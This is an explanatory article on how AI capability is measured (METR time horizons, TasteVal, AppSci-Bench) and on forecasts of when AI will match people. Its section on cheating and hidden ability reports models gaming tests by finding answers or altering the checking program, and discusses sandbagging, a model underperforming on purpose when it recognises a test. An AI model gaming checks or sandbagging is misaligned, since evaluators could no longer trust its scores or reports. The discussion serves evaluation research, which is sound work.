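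Computing limits also matter. Entries to ARC Prize's competition must run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, while leading models run on their developers' computers without these limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) therefore lists their results separately.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on long tasks by how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

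The test has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals generally have the same instructions and tools as the model. METR averages the times of their successful attempts, then has the model try each task six times.

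METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success p for a task that takes people time t. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵏ

The constant k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

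4 = (289 / 27)ᵏ, which gives k ≈ 0.585

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the odds are

(289 / 480)^0.585 ≈ 0.743

and the probability of success is 0.743 / 1.743, or about 43%.

The model's success rate falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. It is almost as likely to complete an eight-hour task as a five-hour one, yet it fails one in five of the tasks that take people 27 minutes. Its 50% horizon is 289 minutes, so if it had a constant chance of going wrong each minute, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes rather than 27. Length therefore explains only part of what makes a task hard for the model.

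GPT-5's results suggest the same. Its time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a long horizon leaves out

Employers expect a programmer to complete more than half of their assignments. If we extend Opus 4.5's curve to a 95% success rate, its time horizon is only about two minutes. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the far end of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few faulty tasks could change it a lot.

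People also fail, but METR uses only their successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes, so the horizon doesn't measure how often they succeed. If half of the experts also failed at five-hour tasks, a model with a five-hour horizon would be about as reliable as they were. To show that a model is as reliable as people, researchers need people's success rate on the same tasks, with the same limits.

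An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. The professionals METR timed had little background on each task, like new hires. If an employee who knows the project could do in two hours what takes a newcomer eight, a model that completes this "eight-hour" task saves the employee two hours.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They have clear instructions, need no cooperation with colleagues, and can be scored by a program. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work and not just on whether it passes automatic checks. It expects horizons in other kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

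The set of tasks is now too easy for the best models. METR can locate the 50% point reliably only if the model usually fails some of the tasks. Otherwise, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding much longer tasks is expensive because every human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a working week.

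METR appears to have published no estimate for GPT-6 Astra by autumn 2026. It doesn't test every leading model, so an untested model may have a longer horizon than any on its list.

### Cheating and hidden ability

A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or changing the program that checks them. A long task with many tools gives it more opportunities to do this. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating and corrects the scores, but it first has to decide how to count an attempt in which the model cheated.

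Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 50, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 20. The last column of the table assumes that the model's curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 8 hours |
| Not at all | 62.5% | 19 hours |
| As success | 70% | 34 hours |

A 20-percentage-point difference in success rate becomes a fourfold difference in time horizon. METR gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it counted cheating, and didn't consider them robust.

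If a test is meant to measure whether a model can do the work, cheating shouldn't count as success. Counting it as failure can underestimate the model, which might have completed the task legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving those attempts out probably overestimates the model, because it is likely to cheat more often on tasks it can't do. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

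*TasteVal* uses an AI auditor to check every submission for rule violations, and people confirm the suspected cases. The best honest submission from the same run then replaces any that broke the rules. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking the results. The audit found no violations in the final submissions of the leading models.

The opposite error is to miss an ability that the model has. GPT-5.6 Sol's public score nearly tripled although the model hadn't changed, so the lower score was mostly evidence about the harness. METR tries to avoid this by first adjusting its harness on a small, separate set of tasks. Whenever a model scores low, better instructions or tools might have helped.

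A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if it recognised the test and had learned that a high score would delay its release. Testers can check for this by disguising the test as ordinary work and seeing whether the score rises. In a small review for *TasteVal*, Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of 16 runs. These mentions are evidence that it thought about being graded, but not that it held back, since it usually responded by following the rules more strictly.

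### Matched limits: research experiments

*TasteVal* tests how well people and AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Its eight tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The 24 experts and the AI systems had the same limits for each attempt, which were 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and 120 hours of elapsed time.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

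compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

The multiplier is the best expert's time to reach a given score divided by the model's time to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. A second measure compares the final results, regardless of computing time. In the table, 1 represents the best human attempt on each task, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

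| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals lie entirely above 1. It was much more efficient than the best expert, but its final results were only slightly better. It refused one of the eight tasks, but this hardly matters, because when *TasteVal* scored everyone on the other seven, Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.25.

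This result is more impressive because the human standard is the best of three attempts per task on average, while each model's figure averages six runs per task.

The equal limits covered computing and clock time, but not money. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. The models' reasoning was also unlimited within the 120 hours. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum, so whether it looked worse or better than the best expert depended on that setting.

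The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which real research often doesn't provide. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The experts always had the scoring method, and they might also have done worse without it.

The strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured early how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the experts nor the models submitted anything that the researchers classed as a new invention, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which group is more original.

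### Matched limits: building tools for a business

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had people and models build AI agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices and answering airline customers. The builder starts with a vague request from a client simulated by a language model, which gives details only when asked. The researchers then test the submitted agent on new cases.

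Two people did each task, with a flexible four-hour limit. The machine was Claude Opus 4.8, running in the researchers' own harness with a three-hour limit. Scores are percentages, and the machine's score is the average of three successful builds.

| Task | Lower human score | Higher human score | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 99 | 99 | 72 |
| Recording customer calls | 45 | 74 | 64 |
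| Compliance review | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| Making slides | 43 | 64 | 70 |
| Airline service | 56 | 68 | 61 |
| Questions about customer data | 51 | 70 | 65 |
| Bank service | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Average | 49 | 66 | 54 |

The machine beat the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks, but it beat the better person only on making slides. Across all seven, it scored about four points below the average and 12 points below the better person. So the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of human standard, even with only two people. The gap to the best person would probably be larger if ten people had tried each task.

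The best of several human attempts is partly the result of luck, so comparing it with a machine's average favors the humans. That comparison is reasonable for testing whether a machine beats the best work a small group can produce. To test whether it beats a typical professional, it is better to use the average of many people.

*AppSci-Bench* compares the AI on its own with people who could use the same model, Opus 4.8, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In *TasteVal*, the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The first comparison is more useful to a firm deciding whether it still needs a person, but the second is a better test of whether the machine has surpassed human ability.

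The people probably benefited from asking better questions. They got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated client, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model. METR gives the requirements at the start of its tasks, so those tasks wouldn't reveal the models' weakness here.

The harness also affected scores on this benchmark. The main score takes the worst of three builds for each test case. When instructed to test and improve its work, Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' harness. But Claude Code used two to three times as much text per build, and without those instructions the researchers' harness did slightly better, so Srivastava and colleagues can't attribute the whole gap to harness design.

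Opus 4.8 also did slightly worse than the best experts on *TasteVal*'s compute multiplier, although its interval is wide enough that it may have done better. Opus 5.5 has since overtaken them on that measure, but *AppSci-Bench* doesn't compare humans with Opus 5 or any later model.

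## When such tests are expected to be passed

Published forecasts of when machines will match or surpass people range from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread arises because they have different tests in mind. A machine could fool a panel of judges long before it can do every job better and more cheaply than people.

### Turing's and Simon's predictions

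In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000, judges would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. This prediction is the source of the 70% rule. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine did well in the game with no restrictions on the questions. The two predictions are compatible, because a machine that fools 30% of judges for five minutes may still be easy to identify in an hour.

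Turing's 1950 prediction came true about 25 years late. No machine had met it by 2000, and Eugene Goostman was a weak case in 2014. GPT-4.5's results in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games went far beyond what Turing had predicted.

The 1952 prediction gives only an earliest date, 2052, so a clear pass before then would refute it. It's debatable whether Jones and Bergen's results already refute it, since the games were short. A pass under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, which require two-hour interviews, would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

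Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they were obviously far from this, and they still can't do it. Even the best model fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, none of which involve physical labour.

### Imitation tests and the parity exam

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor runs until the end of 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on Metaculus to predict the bet's outcome. On 30 October 2025, they gave a computer an 85% chance of passing the test by the deadline.

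That is high for these rules, because a perfect imitator passes about 56% of single trials if the judges can only guess. The forecasters presumably expect several trials or a machine that seems more human than the people it competes with.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median forecast of 10 May 2029 on 17 October 2025. That implies slightly better than even odds of a pass by the end of 2029, about 30 percentage points lower than Metaculus' forecast that month for Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, although the tests sound similar. Only 175 people had answered this question, compared with 525 for the bet, and some of the 175 may have expected stricter rules.

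On 21 November 2025, about 2,800 forecasters gave a 96% chance that before 2040 a machine would pass Anthony's parity exam, in which it competes against three graduate students. In 2022 the figure was 60%, according to forecasters whose arguments Rose Hadshar collected. A current model might well pass, but finding out would require recruiting the students, the interviewers and a grader.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

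Metaculus also has two questions about AGI. The easier one asks about "weakly general" AI. Its original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
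- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, so a bundle of four specialised programs doesn't count. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough evidence that a system passes. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

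*When will the first general AI system be devised* covers the harder question. The Turing test lasts two hours, the judges are told to ask difficult questions, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system also has to answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

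In late October 2025, the Metaculus page for the weak question (Anthony, 2020) showed a median of June 2033 for the general question. That median had barely moved by June 2026 but had moved a lot by October. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the forecast.

| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
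| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

In four months, the median for general AI moved 27 months closer. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September may explain part of this.

The October copy's range for weakly general AI starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the copy's date, so the forecast gave about a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. Some of that probability may come from old predictions that people never updated. But today's best models probably meet the Winograd and SAT requirements easily, and the main obstacle may be that nobody has put one system through all four tests.

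Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median in October was 28.1 months. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. It would be strange for superintelligence to come first. The questions have different forecasters, and medians can't strictly be added, but the inconsistency is a good reason not to rely too much on any single date.

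### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults: following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and quickly learning almost any new video game. They later specified that the biographies and obituaries should be as good as *New York Times* obituaries, a standard most adults couldn't meet.

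Two tasks require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify.

A system that does all the ordinary and expert tasks and converts the proofs has completed seven tasks. To pass, it still needs to complete one of the other three, so the result may depend on whether the judges consider a machine's book worthy of a Pulitzer.

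Marcus and Brundage choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. The judges decide what is technically feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system to do it. This avoids penalising AI for tasks with no commercial value, but the judges have to estimate what a system could do without seeing it.

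The stakes are $2,000 from Marcus against $20,000 from Brundage. If Brundage's chance of winning is p, he breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

This gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only affects who chooses the charities. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet. And as an update to the bet warns, they are not evidence that Marcus thinks he has only a 9% chance of winning.

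### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest in a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026.

Survey respondents predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question was about when machines would be able to perform every occupation. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast probability reaches 50%. In the 2016 survey, that year was 2061 for high-level machine intelligence.

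| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. AI Impacts noted that individual researchers' answers differed widely.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than those of the field as a whole. The survey also has no procedure for determining whether its forecasts were right.

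### What an 80% chance and a median of 2050 mean

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers the panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour.

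The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives a rough overall probability.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
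|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore misleading, since the answers imply a somewhat less than even chance of AGI by then. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8). This is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057.

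These are approximations because the medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply. Here is an invented panel with the same two medians, 80% and 50%.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall probabilities is 27%. The real figure for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could be above or below 40%, and can be calculated exactly from each expert's pair of answers.

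### When programmers become less useful than AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update made the group's dates slightly earlier still.

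No company is likely to have to choose between keeping its engineers and keeping its AI, so outsiders would have to infer which it would prefer. If both are essential, a company might keep the AI simply because it does more of the work, so reaching the milestone wouldn't mean that AI can replace all the engineers.

The group also invited people to predict AI progress during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. People who volunteer for such a survey may expect more progress than other experts do.

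### The forecasts by type of test

The table groups the forecasts by the kind of test they assume.

| Test | Source | Date of forecast | Pass condition | Who decides | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Turing | 1950 | Judges identify the machine at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Not specified | About 2000 |
| Imitation | Turing | 1952 | Does well in the unrestricted game | Not specified | 2052 or later |
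| Imitation | Barnett | October 2025 | Passes under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Committee of three | 85% chance by end of 2029 |
| Comparison | Anthony | November 2025 | Outscores two of three graduate students | Independent grader | 96% chance before 2040 |
| List of tasks | Marcus and Brundage | December 2024 | Eight of ten tasks | Agreed judges | Bet on end of 2027 |
| List of tasks | Metaculus, weak | October 2026 | Turing test, pronouns, SAT and video game | Author and two experts, if disputed | September 2027 |
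| List of tasks | Metaculus, general | October 2026 | Two-hour Turing test, exams, programming and model car | Metaculus | November 2030 |
| One profession | AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | Company would give up its engineers before its AI | Nobody | Mid-2028 |
| All non-physical jobs | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | Majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
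| All work | Simon | 1965 | Any work a man can do | Nobody | 1985 |
| All work | AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2042 |
| All work | AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation | Nobody | 2098 |

### Why the dates differ

Harder tests are usually expected to be passed later. Metaculus forecasters expect AI to pass the four-task list about three years before the harder list. The expected date depends as much on the pass mark as on the range of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. The researchers project that by 2030 the best models will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success, but only at "minimally sufficient quality". A system could meet this standard and still perform far below a 90th-percentile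 professional.

The wording of the question has a large effect on forecasts. Researchers surveyed in AI Impacts' latest survey expected machines to be able to do every task 56 years before they could do every occupation. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to economic deployment, which takes longer than developing the capability. This explanation doesn't fit the question well, because AI Impacts asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of computer work, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

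The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar inconsistency in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Bostrom might apply a lower standard, which would explain the higher probability for the earlier date.

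Including physical tasks should make a test harder to pass, since the machine then needs a body as well as good judgement. Marcus and Brundage excluded such tasks partly so that their bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. But including physical tasks can't explain all the differences between forecasts. AI Impacts' question about every task includes physical work and has a forecast date of 2042, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question excludes it and has a later date. The two groups asked different people and set different standards, so the effect of including physical work is hard to isolate.

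The definitions also differ on cost, so a system that costs three times as much as a professional could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

Finally, a machine may be able to pass a test years before anyone pays to run it. Recruiting experts, building a robot to assemble a model car and timing people on month-long tasks all cost money, and a company may have little to gain from resolving a forecasting question. Metaculus's weak question uses the date when the system and its abilities become public, so delays in testing or announcement make the recorded date later. The Forecasting Research Institute's rule requires a commercially available system, which adds a further delay if a company keeps its best model private.

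### The case for early dates

AI systems already do much of the work of building better AI systems. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged in November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent work for every human workday. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner, and forecasts that assume a steady pace would predict dates that are too late.

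*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, compared with seconds in 2023. It argues that AI research may be one of the first kinds of work that machines take over completely. The work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it and plenty of data about how their own staff work.

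These numbers don't show how much faster research has become. A company can let AI write nearly all its code and still wait for people to decide what to try next. A workday of agent effort may also be worth much less than a good researcher's workday.

The trend on ordinary text-based work also supports early dates. Mertens and colleagues found that success on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In odds, that is a rise from 1.5 to about 2.33, a factor of 1.56 in 15 months. If the odds keep growing at this rate for another five years, they reach

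2.33 × 1.56⁴ ≈ 14

or a success rate of about 93% in the third quarter of 2030. This rough calculation falls in the middle of Mertens and colleagues' range. Both results assume that the trend continues, and neither shows that machines will do the work better than people.

### The case for late dates or no arrival

People who expect late dates often think current methods won't be enough. In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters argued that deep learning has limits that more computing power and data can't overcome. Others pointed out that AI researchers have made overoptimistic predictions for about 75 years.

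The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore hold both views, perhaps because they expect the breakthrough soon.

A feedback loop in AI research could also be weak. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the goals of AI research are often unclear, and researchers may wait a long time to find out if a new algorithm has made a model better. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would happen in two within the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%. Even the best models have gaps. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers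 can complete, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.

Outside events could affect when machines pass these tests. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament considered war, which might halt research or speed it up through an arms race. Regulation could also slow AI development or keep a capable system off the market.

In the broadest tests, machines may take longest to master the last few tasks. A machine that beats professionals at accounting, law and programming doesn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if it is still a mediocre negotiator.

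Very few experts say that AGI is impossible; only 3.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll did. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 20% chance to no agreement on AGI before 2100, but that figure also includes the possibilities that AGI arrives later or that the panel never reaches a majority.

### The record of past forecasts

Simon's prediction and Turing's 1950 prediction were both too early. Recent forecasts of narrower achievements have more often been too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

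In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the longest task an AI could complete with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, would take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The prediction may still prove accurate, but it allowed for only 18 more minutes of progress over the rest of the year.

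Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey did better. Their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. This is only one year's result, but it is evidence against the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI.

Forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2051. Their median had fallen to 2028 by October 2022, and The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026. That month ended with no recorded pass. By June 2026 the median had returned to 2028, and it then moved to September 2027. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

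The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have only moved their forecasts earlier. Between 2016 and 2024, their expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. If forecasters can predict that their next revision will also be towards an earlier date, they should already have moved the date. But benchmark results are weak evidence for moving it, because machines can do better than expected on every benchmark and still take longer than expected to master whole occupations.
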